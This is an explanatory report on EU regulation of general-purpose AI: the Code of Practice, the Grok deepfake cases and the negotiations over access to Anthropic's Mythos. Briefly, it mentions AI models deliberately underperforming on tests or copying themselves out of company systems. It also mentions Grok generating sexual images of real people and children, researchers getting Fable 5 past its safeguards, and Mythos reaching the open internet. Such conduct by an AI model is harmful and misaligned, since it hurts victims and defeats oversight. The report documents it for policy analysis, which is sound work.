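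Drafters can merge commitments, so the lower number does not prove that the Code became weaker. Losing the indicators matters more, because the final text relies heavily on words such as "appropriate", "adequate" and "state-of-the-art", and the AI Office needs enough expertise to argue with a developer about what they mean for a particular model.

Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* argues that some people in the EU treated Big Tech signatures as the measure of the Code's success, which let companies use the prospect of not signing as leverage. This is plausible, because a voluntary code that no large developer signs has little use. But it is difficult to trace any change to a particular company, because the chairs took comments from developers, civil society and independent experts. The Commission was open about wanting to please industry. When its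 executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, urged companies to sign, she described the Code as "aligned with their needs", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

The final text appeared on 10 July 2025. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial online edition by one of the vice-chairs, reproduces it with a statement from the experts behind the safety chapter. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would ever need that chapter, and they warned that the 10^25 threshold could cover hundreds of models within a few years. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people; a year later it had about 40.

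### Documentation and copyright

The transparency chapter gives providers a form for recording everything the Act requires them to document about a model. Each item is marked for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream" companies, which build products on the model. A signatory keeps the record for ten years after release. If a downstream company needs more information to understand the model or meet its own obligations, the signatory normally has 14 days to supply it.

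When the AI Office asks for information from the form, it has to state the legal basis and purpose of the request and ask only for the items it strictly needs. Signatories are encouraged, but not required, to consider publishing any of the information.

The copyright chapter builds on an EU directive from 2019, which lets companies copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rights holder has not opted out. Under the Code, signatories put their policy for respecting those opt-outs in a single document and accept several practical rules:

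- They do not bypass paywalls, and their crawlers (programs that copy web pages) skip sites that European courts or authorities recognise as persistent commercial pirates.
- Their crawlers obey robots.txt, a file in which a website tells crawlers what to leave alone, and other opt-out signals that are widely adopted and that machines can read.
- They take technical steps to stop their models from reproducing protected training material unlawfully, and forbid infringing uses in their terms.
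- They give rights holders a contact point and answer their complaints within a reasonable time.

The crawler rules apply only when the signatory collects the data itself or has someone collect it on its behalf. If it trains on a dataset that somebody else scraped, copyright law still applies, but the Code adds nothing. A newspaper that refuses to let its articles be used for AI training may worry that it will also drop out of Google's search results, and the Code only encourages companies with search engines to prevent this.

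Following the chapter helps a company show that it has the policy the AI Act requires, but courts can still find that its training infringed copyright.

### The public summary of training content

The Code does not cover the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires. The Commission published a separate template for the summary in July 2025, after a long dispute about how much detail to demand.

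Authors, publishers and music companies wanted enough detail to find out whether a developer had used their works. Without it, they can hardly check that a company respected an opt-out, and they have little leverage when negotiating a licence. Developers regard the exact sources and mixture of their data as a trade secret, since a competitor could use a full list to build a similar dataset. The Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding by themselves, are closer to the developers' position. They call for a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, with due regard for trade secrets.

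The template follows that approach. Providers describe the main types of data, name the large public datasets they used, and explain in general terms what they licensed or took from users. For scraped data, they list the top 10% of web domains by the amount of content collected. Smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large newspaper can therefore expect to find its website on the list, but the owner of a small site probably won't find theirs, and a novelist cannot check whether a particular book was used.

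This also weakens the Code's complaints procedure. Complaints must be "sufficiently precise and adequately substantiated", which is hard for people who cannot tell whether the company used their work.

### The safety chapter, from framework to release

The safety and security chapter, by far the longest, concerns only models with systemic risk. It turns the duties in Article 55 into a sequence of steps for a signatory to finish before releasing a model.

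The company first writes a framework describing how it manages systemic risk. The framework defines risk tiers, mainly levels of capability, and outlines the safeguards each tier would require. It also includes the company's estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far. The company completes the framework at least two weeks before release, gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of completing it, and reviews it at least once a year.

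The company then identifies the risks of the particular model. Every signatory must examine four: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm. It must also look for other systemic risks, such as those to public health or democratic processes, and write scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm.

The company then has to evaluate the model in a way that brings out its full abilities, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look safe. Its testers should be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model, and they must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. Where appropriate, the testers get access to a version with the fewest safeguards, and at least 20 business days is appropriate for most tests. Lighter tests begin earlier, at points the company chooses in advance,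 such as a given amount of training compute. A company that signs therefore accepts some duties over unreleased models, on which the Act itself is unclear.

The company uses the results and other evidence to estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be. It can express the estimate in figures or with a label such as "moderate". It then compares the risk with its own risk tiers, leaving a safety margin in case tests are faulty or safeguards fail. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not continue developing, releasing or using the model until it has reduced the risk.

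This is the least strict part of the chapter, because each company decides for itself how much risk is acceptable. It has to justify its criteria to the AI Office, and its tiers for the four risks that every company must assess have to be measurable. But the Code sets no common limit, so two companies could make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both comply.

To reduce a risk, the company can filter the training data, monitor what users ask and what the model answers, train the model to refuse some requests, or at first release it only to vetted users. It must also protect the model's weights from theft, at a minimum by insiders and by a group of about ten skilled hackers with several months and up to €1 million. Insiders include AI models that might try to copy themselves out of the company's systems. The company must plan for hostile governments, which can spend far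 more, only if it expects them to attack.

The Code also requires outside evaluators, who must be financially independent of the company and qualified for the risk in question. A company can skip them if the model is no more dangerous than one it has already assessed, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. Companies could end up using the second exception often, since few organisations can test frontier models. After release, the company must give a suitable number of independent researchers free access for testing. It may not retaliate against those who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

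The last step before release is a report to the AI Office, in which the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. The report includes the evaluation results, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and an outline of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months. It is due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.

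The AI Office does not have to approve the report, so a company can release its model as soon as it has submitted the report. Companies normally update the reports for their most capable models every six months. Signatories also promise to report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. They publish only summaries of the framework and the report, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

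### Who signed

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral all signed the whole Code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) listed them among the first 26 signatories on 1 August 2025, the day the Commission confirmed the Code as a way to show compliance. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed only 21 full signatories, plus xAI for one chapter. The firms no longer listed include small ones such as Accexible, which still appeared in April. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, three of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list.

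Some companies signed without much enthusiasm. OpenAI called the Code a workable way to meet EU rules and expand in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*. Mistral had joined other European firms in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, but the Commission refused. Google signed but warned that parts of the Act could have unintended consequences, according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said his company would probably sign and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry.

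Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. They also sit on a task force, chaired by the AI Office, that works on applying the Code consistently. Many of the Code's commitments are loosely worded, so a say in how they are applied is probably worth having.

xAI, Elon Musk's company, accepted only the safety and security chapter. It said that the rest of the Act and the Code contained requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and called the copyright provisions "clearly over-reach", in the statement printed in The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's* (2025). This was an odd bargain, because xAI took on the longest and most demanding chapter and turned down the two short ones. It gained little legally, since the Act's own duties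 on documentation and copyright still apply to it. It did avoid specific promises about piracy sites, infringing outputs and complaints from rights holders.

### Meta's reasons, and how they compare with the text

Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, wrote on 18 July 2025 that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He said the Code created legal uncertainties for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also predicted that the Code would "throttle" frontier AI in Europe (City AM, *Meta*).

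Kaplan is partly right about legal uncertainty. Much of the Code depends on what counts as appropriate, and following it does not guarantee that a company is safe from enforcement. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a "presumption of conformity" for signatories, but in the Code's own words, adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Still, if Meta wanted certainty, refusing to sign was a poor way to get it, because a company that refuses is left with Article 55, which is vaguer than the Code.

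His complaint about scope is stronger. The Code covers independent evaluators, forecasts of future capabilities, board committees and a "healthy risk culture", none of which Article 55 mentions. But the Act's recitals mention external testing and governance processes as ways to manage systemic risk, and developers need some sort of organisation to meet a duty to assess and mitigate risks. "Far beyond" is an exaggeration, but the drafters did choose a demanding reading of a short article.

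The Code also calls for signatories to withdraw or recall a model if necessary. A company that publishes its weights, as Meta did with its Llama models, cannot do this for copies already downloaded. The drafters made some allowances for such companies. For example, the duty to guard the weights ends once they are public, and publishing them is one way to give outside evaluators access.

The prediction about throttling is the hardest to test because European launches were already late for other reasons, including the data protection dispute that delayed Meta AI.

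### What refusal has cost Meta

Meta must still meet the AI Act's duties even though it refused to sign the Code. It has to devise its own methods and convince the AI Office that they are adequate. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, non-signatories should expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

By late 2026 there was little public sign that refusing to sign had hurt Meta. The Commission's known actions against the company that year came under laws other than the AI Act. In a competition case, it ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' access to WhatsApp. On 3 December it issued preliminary findings over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Signing did not protect other companies from scrutiny. Euronews' *EU’s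 AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the first enforcement test of the AI Act's rules involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed.

It is too early to conclude that refusing to sign has no consequences. The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and any extra questions from the AI Office need not become public. The Llama models that Meta released before August 2025 are also still in their grace period.

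## Grok: one product before many regulators

xAI signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice in the summer of 2025. That winter its chatbot, Grok, produced sexualised images of real people, some of them children, for users of Elon Musk's social network X. Five European authorities took up the matter, and none of their cases had ended by early December 2026.

### What Grok produced, and how much of it

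Users needed only a photo and a short instruction to create an image with Grok. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, they used ordinary photos that people had posted online, and the victims included celebrities and politicians. Grok has its own account on X, so users could create and spread the images there.

The usual estimate is that Grok made at least 23,000 sexual images of children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) takes this figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that examined a random sample of Grok's images and scaled up the result. Sexual images of children made up a small part of the sample, so a few doubtful classifications could change the total considerably. "At least" is therefore too strong, though the true number would be alarming even if it were several times lower.

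Vergnolle blames weak safeguards. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. OpenAI and Google had shown that stronger safeguards were possible. Both block requests to show a person naked, although users can sometimes get around the block.

X at first held its users responsible. In early January it said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). By mid-January it had also restricted the editing of photos into explicit images.

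The restrictions worked only in part. A Wired investigation, described in Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d'héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026), found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician still available on Grok's own website in June. Instructions for evading the limits circulated openly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Grok still made sexualised images when users said outright that the person had not consented. The article does not make clear who tested this or when, so the Wired investigation is better evidence.

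### Why the AI Act was little help at first

In January 2026 the Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, so it had no direct leverage over Grok, as heise's *Sexual deepfakes from Grok on X* noted.

Earlier enforcement powers might not have made much difference. The Act's list of prohibited practices did not cover sexual deepfakes, and sexual imagery is not among the four risks that the safety chapter requires every signatory to examine. The AI Office could have argued that the images met the Act's definition of systemic risk because Grok endangered fundamental rights on a large scale. But it would have been the first to make that argument, and X would surely have contested it.

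The authorities used older laws instead.

| Authority | Law | Main question | Opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | DSA | Did X assess and reduce the risks of adding Grok to its platform? | 26 January 2026 |
| Irish Data Protection Commission | GDPR | Could X lawfully use people's data to train Grok and to make images of them? | April 2025 (training), February 2026 (images) |
| Ofcom | UK Online Safety Act | Did X protect people in the UK from illegal content? | 12 January 2026 |
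| Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) | UK data protection law | Did X and xAI use personal data lawfully and build in safeguards? | 3 February 2026 |
| Paris prosecutors | French criminal law | Did the companies or their managers commit crimes? | January 2025, later extended to Grok's deepfakes |

### The Commission and the missing risk assessment

Article 34 of the DSA requires very large platforms to assess their risks every year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks, and Article 42 requires them to send their reports to the Commission. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) said the Commission would examine whether X had met these requirements for Grok, including whether it had submitted a special report before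 deployment.

The Commission does not have to show who was to blame for any particular image, because a missing assessment would itself be a breach.

heise states as a fact that X made no assessment, although the Commission is still investigating the point. Vergnolle offers some support. She found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one of them rates the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". The annual reports cannot settle whether X sent the Commission a separate one, but they make it hard to believe that X took the risk seriously.

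Vergnolle found that Grok comes in three variants, which she considers either part of X or systems closely enough related to belong in X's assessment. X might answer that Grok is a different service from the social network. Vergnolle's view is convincing for the Grok account on X, where the images spread, but less so for the standalone app and website, which people can use without using the social network.

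The Commission could have ordered interim measures while it investigated, and threatened to do so "in the absence of meaningful adjustments to the X service" (Gazette.ie, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). According to heise, officials saw no need for immediate action because X had repeatedly adjusted its filters. Bellissens (2026) notes in *European Commission investigates Grok's DSA compliance* that the Commission could also accept binding promises from X. That might end the case without a fine.

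X's previous DSA case gives an idea of the likely pace. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the law, as Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, describes. None of the three breaches concerned Grok:

- X's paid blue checkmarks misled users about who was behind an account.
- Its public archive of advertisements was incomplete and unreliable.
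- It obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, so the decision took two years. If the Grok investigation takes as long, a decision would come in early 2028. The Commission approved X's plan for correcting the earlier breaches only in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026). Part of the 2023 investigation is still open, and in January the Commission extended it to X's plan to let Grok choose which posts people see.

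### Ireland's formal inquiries and informal requests

The Irish Data Protection Commission took X to court in 2024. In April 2025 it opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok, and in February 2026 it opened another about sexualised images. Neither inquiry appears to have produced a decision.

The authority got a quicker result with an informal request. X's AI agent, Grok Bot, gathers information for users, including information about other people, and X was training its models on that information. The authority asked X to stop, and X confirmed that it had, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays a Politico report from November.

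On 4 December the Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), it did not name the companies but declared that such training breaks the GDPR. Companies can now plan around that position, but it does not help the people whose photos Grok altered.

### Britain's gap between the platform and the chatbot

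Ofcom acted faster than the Commission. It contacted X on 5 January and gave the company four days to explain itself, and X met the deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January. When X restricted image editing, Ofcom called this a "welcome development" but continued its investigation, according to the law firm CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*. In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using the regulator's own accounts and devices, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026).

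The Online Safety Act fits X much better than it fits Grok. Ofcom (2026) explained in February that a chatbot escapes the Act entirely if it meets three conditions:

- people can interact only with the chatbot and not with other users;
- it does not search several websites or databases for its answers;
- it cannot generate pornography.

Even when a chatbot is covered, the Act applies to only some of its output. Ofcom could therefore investigate how X dealt with illegal images on the social network, but not how the standalone Grok service created them. It was still considering whether xAI had broken the separate rule that pornographic services must check users' ages.

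The ICO's case partly fills this gap because it covers both xAI and X, and both the development and use of Grok. An altered photo of a real person is personal data, whether or not anyone shares it. The ICO had not announced an outcome by early December.

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X. It had found that some accounts with no age check could reach pornography on the platform, and X corrected this immediately. Ofcom says in *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) that the fault was not directly related to the reports about Grok. It has set aside the part of the investigation that covered duties to protect children from harmful content, without making any findings, to concentrate on illegal content and complaints.

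Ofcom says it is still gathering evidence in the case. If it finds grounds to believe that X broke the law, it must issue a provisional notice and consider X's reply before it can impose a fine. The News International makes an outcome sound closer than it is by describing the case as entering the phase in which Ofcom decides.

Ofcom cannot itself order an urgent fix, but it can ask a court to have a site blocked or cut off from payments and advertising. Griffiths (2026), Ofcom's head of online safety, explains in *Online Safety Act*, a letter to a House of Lords committee, that an interim order takes about as much evidence as a full one. He suggested that Parliament consider letting Ofcom require urgent action itself. That would help, but the Commission already has a similar power and chose not to use it against X.

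### The criminal investigation in Paris

The French case began before the scandal over Grok's sexual deepfakes. Paris prosecutors opened it on 12 January 2025 after two complaints about allegedly biased algorithms on X, one of them from a French lawmaker, according to Reuters. Bloomberg's *Musk Snubs French in Case Over Grok Sexual Images, AFP Says* (2026) reports that prosecutors asked that July for access to X's recommendation engine and data on users' posts. They later expanded the case to cover Holocaust denial by Grok, which is a crime in France, and the sexual deepfakes.

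On 3 February 2026 the prosecutors searched X's Paris offices. They also summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to interviews on 20 April. Musk did not come. DPA's *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (2026) notes that the interviews were voluntary, so neither he nor Yaccarino broke the law by staying away.

On 7 May the prosecutors announced that investigating judges would take over the case. They asked the judges to place Musk, Yaccarino and three companies, including X Corp and xAI, under formal investigation, which is a step towards a possible trial, not a finding of guilt. If someone ignores a summons to be placed under formal investigation, the judges can issue a warrant that has the same effect, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026), so Musk can't stop the case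 by staying in the United States.

The prosecutors also suspect that someone staged the deepfake controversy to raise the value of Musk's companies before a stock market listing, and they alerted the American authorities, according to CP24's *French Prosecutors summon Elon Musk over allegations of child abuse images* (2026). This will be much harder to prove than the allegation that X spread illegal images. According to Clubic, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company and now xAI's owner, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million when it prepared to go public.

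The judges had apparently not acted on the request by late August. Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, who heads the prosecutors' cybercrime section, was then about to publish a book calling for Musk to face formal investigation. The timing was unwise, because a prosecutor who writes a book about her struggle with a suspect while his case is open makes it easier for him to call the case personal.

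### How X and Musk have answered

Musk said in July 2025 that the French investigation was "politically motivated", and he called the search of X's offices a "political attack", according to Euronews' *Elon Musk faces criminal probe in France* (2026). *Elon Musk summoned to France to face criminal charges* reports that the US Justice Department declined to help the French. Musk welcomed the refusal, writing, "This needs to stop." These objections rest on a free-speech argument that European governments use investigations of platforms to control what people may say on them.

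The argument is weak on the images. American law also prohibits sexual images of children, and *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that the United States now requires platforms to remove non-consensual AI-made intimate images within 48 hours. The EU sets no such deadline. Musk has a better argument about the original French complaint, because investigating whether an algorithm favours certain political views brings prosecutors close to judging political speech. The prosecutors combined both subjects in one case, which lets him defend himself on the algorithm, the easier of the two.

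The DSA and the Online Safety Act require platforms to deal with risks they could foresee, even though users who ask for illegal images can also be prosecuted. X's claim that users are responsible is therefore not an adequate defence either.

X has also challenged a regulator's powers in court, in a dispute that was not about Grok. It argued that Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, was exceeding its powers in how it handled users' complaints, and lost in the Irish High Court in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Elon Musk's 'X' loses High Court challenge handling of complaints* (2026).

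Parallel proceedings are difficult for a company in X's position, which must answer overlapping questions under different rules and deadlines. An explanation that satisfies a regulator might later interest a prosecutor. The rule against double punishment limits penalties but does not prevent several authorities from investigating at once.

### Whether the overlap helped

There is little sign that X moved faster because so many authorities were involved. The most important change, the restriction on editing photos, came in mid-January, after Ofcom had written to X but before the Commission and the two data protection authorities opened their cases on the images. Public anger may have mattered as much as Ofcom's letter. The later improvements to age checks and training data each followed a specific complaint from one regulator.

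Some of the regulators' work is duplicated. The Irish and British data protection authorities are applying nearly identical laws to the same product, and the Commission and Ofcom are both examining how X assessed the same risks. The Irish Times' *X faces Irish investigation over concerns children not protected from pornography* (2026) reports that Coimisiún na Meán began investigating X's age checks in September. Ofcom set that subject aside a month later. Much of this duplication follows from Brexit, since a British regulator cannot rely on a decision from Dublin or Brussels to protect people in the UK.

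The separate cases do cover more than a single case would. The ICO can examine xAI where Ofcom cannot, French judges can pursue managers personally, and the Commission can base a fine on worldwide turnover. But eleven months after the scandal, nobody had fined X over it, and victims still had no official finding that X had broken the law.

### The ban on systems that make such images

Lawmakers responded by using the AI omnibus to add a ban to the AI Act. The ban has been in force since 2 December 2026 and covers child sexual abuse material. It also covers realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show that person in a sexual act, without their explicit consent.

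*Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) explains that the EU measure against sexualized deepfakes applies to general chatbots as well as purpose-built "nudifier" apps. A system is exempt if it has adequate technical safeguards against generating such deepfakes. People who remove the safeguards from an open model become responsible for the altered version, so the original developer is not responsible for every misuse.

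The AI Office itself is responsible for enforcing the ban against Grok, because Grok is part of a very large platform. Köver writes that national authorities will enforce the ban, with the AI Office coordinating, which is true for most small apps.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not enforced its existing ones. She is right that the DSA already covered Grok on X. But the DSA's strictest duties apply only to the largest platforms, and Shultz and colleagues found that most sexual deepfakes are on small sites, often outside Europe. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. Only eight had manipulated images online at the time. Most of the others appeared in leftover search results or on pages that advertised nudifier apps beside their names. A ban on the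 tools at least covers those apps, although anonymous operators abroad may ignore it.

The ban simplifies what the AI Office has to prove about Grok. The office must show that the system makes prohibited images and that its safeguards are inadequate, but it no longer needs to argue about systemic risk or find fault with a risk assessment. X will probably dispute that its safeguards are inadequate, because users also bypass the filters of more careful companies. The ban does not apply to last winter's images, which still fall under the older laws.

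## Claude Mythos: five months of negotiation over access to a model

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 and offered it only to organisations it had chosen, which at first included no EU body. Nobody could test it just by opening an account, as Ofcom's researchers could with Grok. The EU sought access for five months before its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the model in September.

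### Why Anthropic withheld the model

Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it did not plan to release the model to the public. The model was unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, software flaws that let an attacker steal data or take over a machine. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

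An outside test supports Anthropic's claims about what Mythos can do, which is useful because companies have reason to exaggerate their products' abilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, which had early access, simulates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps. Mythos completed an average of 22 steps and the next best model, an older Claude, completed 16, according to CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*. Mythos was also the only model that had finished all 32.

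People can use such a model to repair software or to break into it. Anthropic wanted defenders to have a head start over attackers, so it set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations the model to search their own code for flaws. The 11 launch partners, all American, included Amazon's cloud division, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use.

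### Pressure from Brussels, and an offer from OpenAI

The Commission asked Anthropic for access to Mythos and did not get it. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, quoted in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026), said the two sides had met four or five times by 11 May. The same month, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules were not ready for the new AI hacking tools and asked for ENISA to get access, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

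The Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the subject on 6 May. Anthropic declined to attend, citing the "short notice" of the invitation, which the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak called "extremely worrying" (Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow*). Lucilla Sioli, who directs the AI Office, told members that from 2 August the Commission would be able to demand information and access to models. Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models* also reports that another Dutch member, Bart Groothuis, complained that most of the risk came from outdated software that companies had never replaced.

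Officials were calmer than the politicians. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that Hans de Vries of ENISA did not expect a "doomsday", because companies were already successfully repairing their software with less sophisticated models. That is a fair point about defence, but it doesn't address the members' complaint that European authorities had to rely on other people's descriptions of Mythos.

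In the second week of May, George Osborne, a former British chancellor who runs OpenAI's dealings with governments, wrote to the Commission and offered access to a model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. Schaefer identifies it as a version of GPT-5.5 for cybersecurity. OpenAI's plan covered the AI Office, national governments and European businesses, and included briefings from its engineers. Osborne said that AI labs "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI had a good deal to gain from saying so, since its rival Anthropic had just annoyed an authority that would soon supervise them both. But the offer made Anthropic's position harder to defend, because it showed that a developer could share a restricted cyber model with the EU.

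Anthropic did appear before the committee on 14 July. The committee had asked for Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, but Anthropic sent Donny Greenberg, a member of its technical staff. According to White, in *MEPs question Anthropic's EU standing, discuss digital sovereignty*, Van Sparrentak concluded that the company "doesn't care about Europe". That was harsh, given that Anthropic had already offered ENISA access. But members mainly wanted to know about company policy and American control, which Heck would have been better placed to discuss.

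### What Anthropic and the EU had to agree on

Commission officials planned to meet Anthropic in San Francisco on 28 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing and would be the first EU body to do so, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, each of which would first have to meet its security requirements.

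ENISA had only an offer of access. Pisonero Hernández reports in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that, according to a source close to the talks, the two sides still needed a framework for "secure access" on the European side. Secure access matters because anyone who stole ENISA's login, or misused it from inside, would have a very capable hacking tool.

The other open question was how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model. heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos* attributes this to the Financial Times, which cited people familiar with the discussions. Neither side explained the problem in public, but it probably arises because customers send their requests to computers run by Anthropic, Amazon, Google or Microsoft instead of receiving a copy of Mythos. An agency that uses Mythos to check an EU institution's software therefore has to send the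 code to an American company, which may then hold both the code and a list of its unrepaired flaws.

Anthropic needs to look at what customers send to catch misuse. For Fable 5, a related model that it sold to the public, it keeps customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. Reducing this monitoring to protect ENISA's secrets would make it harder for Anthropic to notice someone misusing ENISA's account.

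### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and blocked most requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and only a small number of Glasswing partners received it.

Three days later, at 5.21 pm Washington time on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

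The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case to show how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still added a filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. These figures come from Anthropic, which wanted the order lifted. But researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, which makes a worldwide ban look like an overreaction.

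The legal basis was new as well. The department required a licence for any export of the models to a foreign person, and treated remote use as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department's published advice since 2009 had been that using software over the internet was not an export. The department relied partly on a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but applied the order to people from every country, including allies. An American company with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside.

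ENISA's talks with Anthropic, arranged before the order, went ahead on 18 June. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud* describes Anthropic as caught between its offer to a European agency and an instruction from its own government. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early partners, including the American firms Cisco and Dragos, kept access to the older Mythos Preview. It describes ENISA as cut off, although the agency had not yet started using the model.

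Washington restored access in stages, and Americans came first:

- On 26 June it allowed Mythos 5 to return to selected organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure in the United States. There were around 100 of them, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*.
- On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.
- On 1 July Fable 5 became available again worldwide.

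Foreign Glasswing partners had to wait longer for Mythos 5. Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about them, so in practice the company could not freely choose whom to admit even after the formal controls ended. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

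Anthropic also promised the US government earlier access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. American officials will be able to test the models and their safeguards before a broad release, and Anthropic will provide computing power and staff to work alongside them. At that point the EU, which had a law on the subject, was still negotiating over access to a model that Anthropic had already released.

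### What ENISA received in September

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) counts the delay from June, when Anthropic released the model to selected partners. The delay was five months from the first announcement in April. The day before the Commission's confirmation, Anthropic had disclosed that Mythos 5 was among the models that had reached the open internet during faulty tests.

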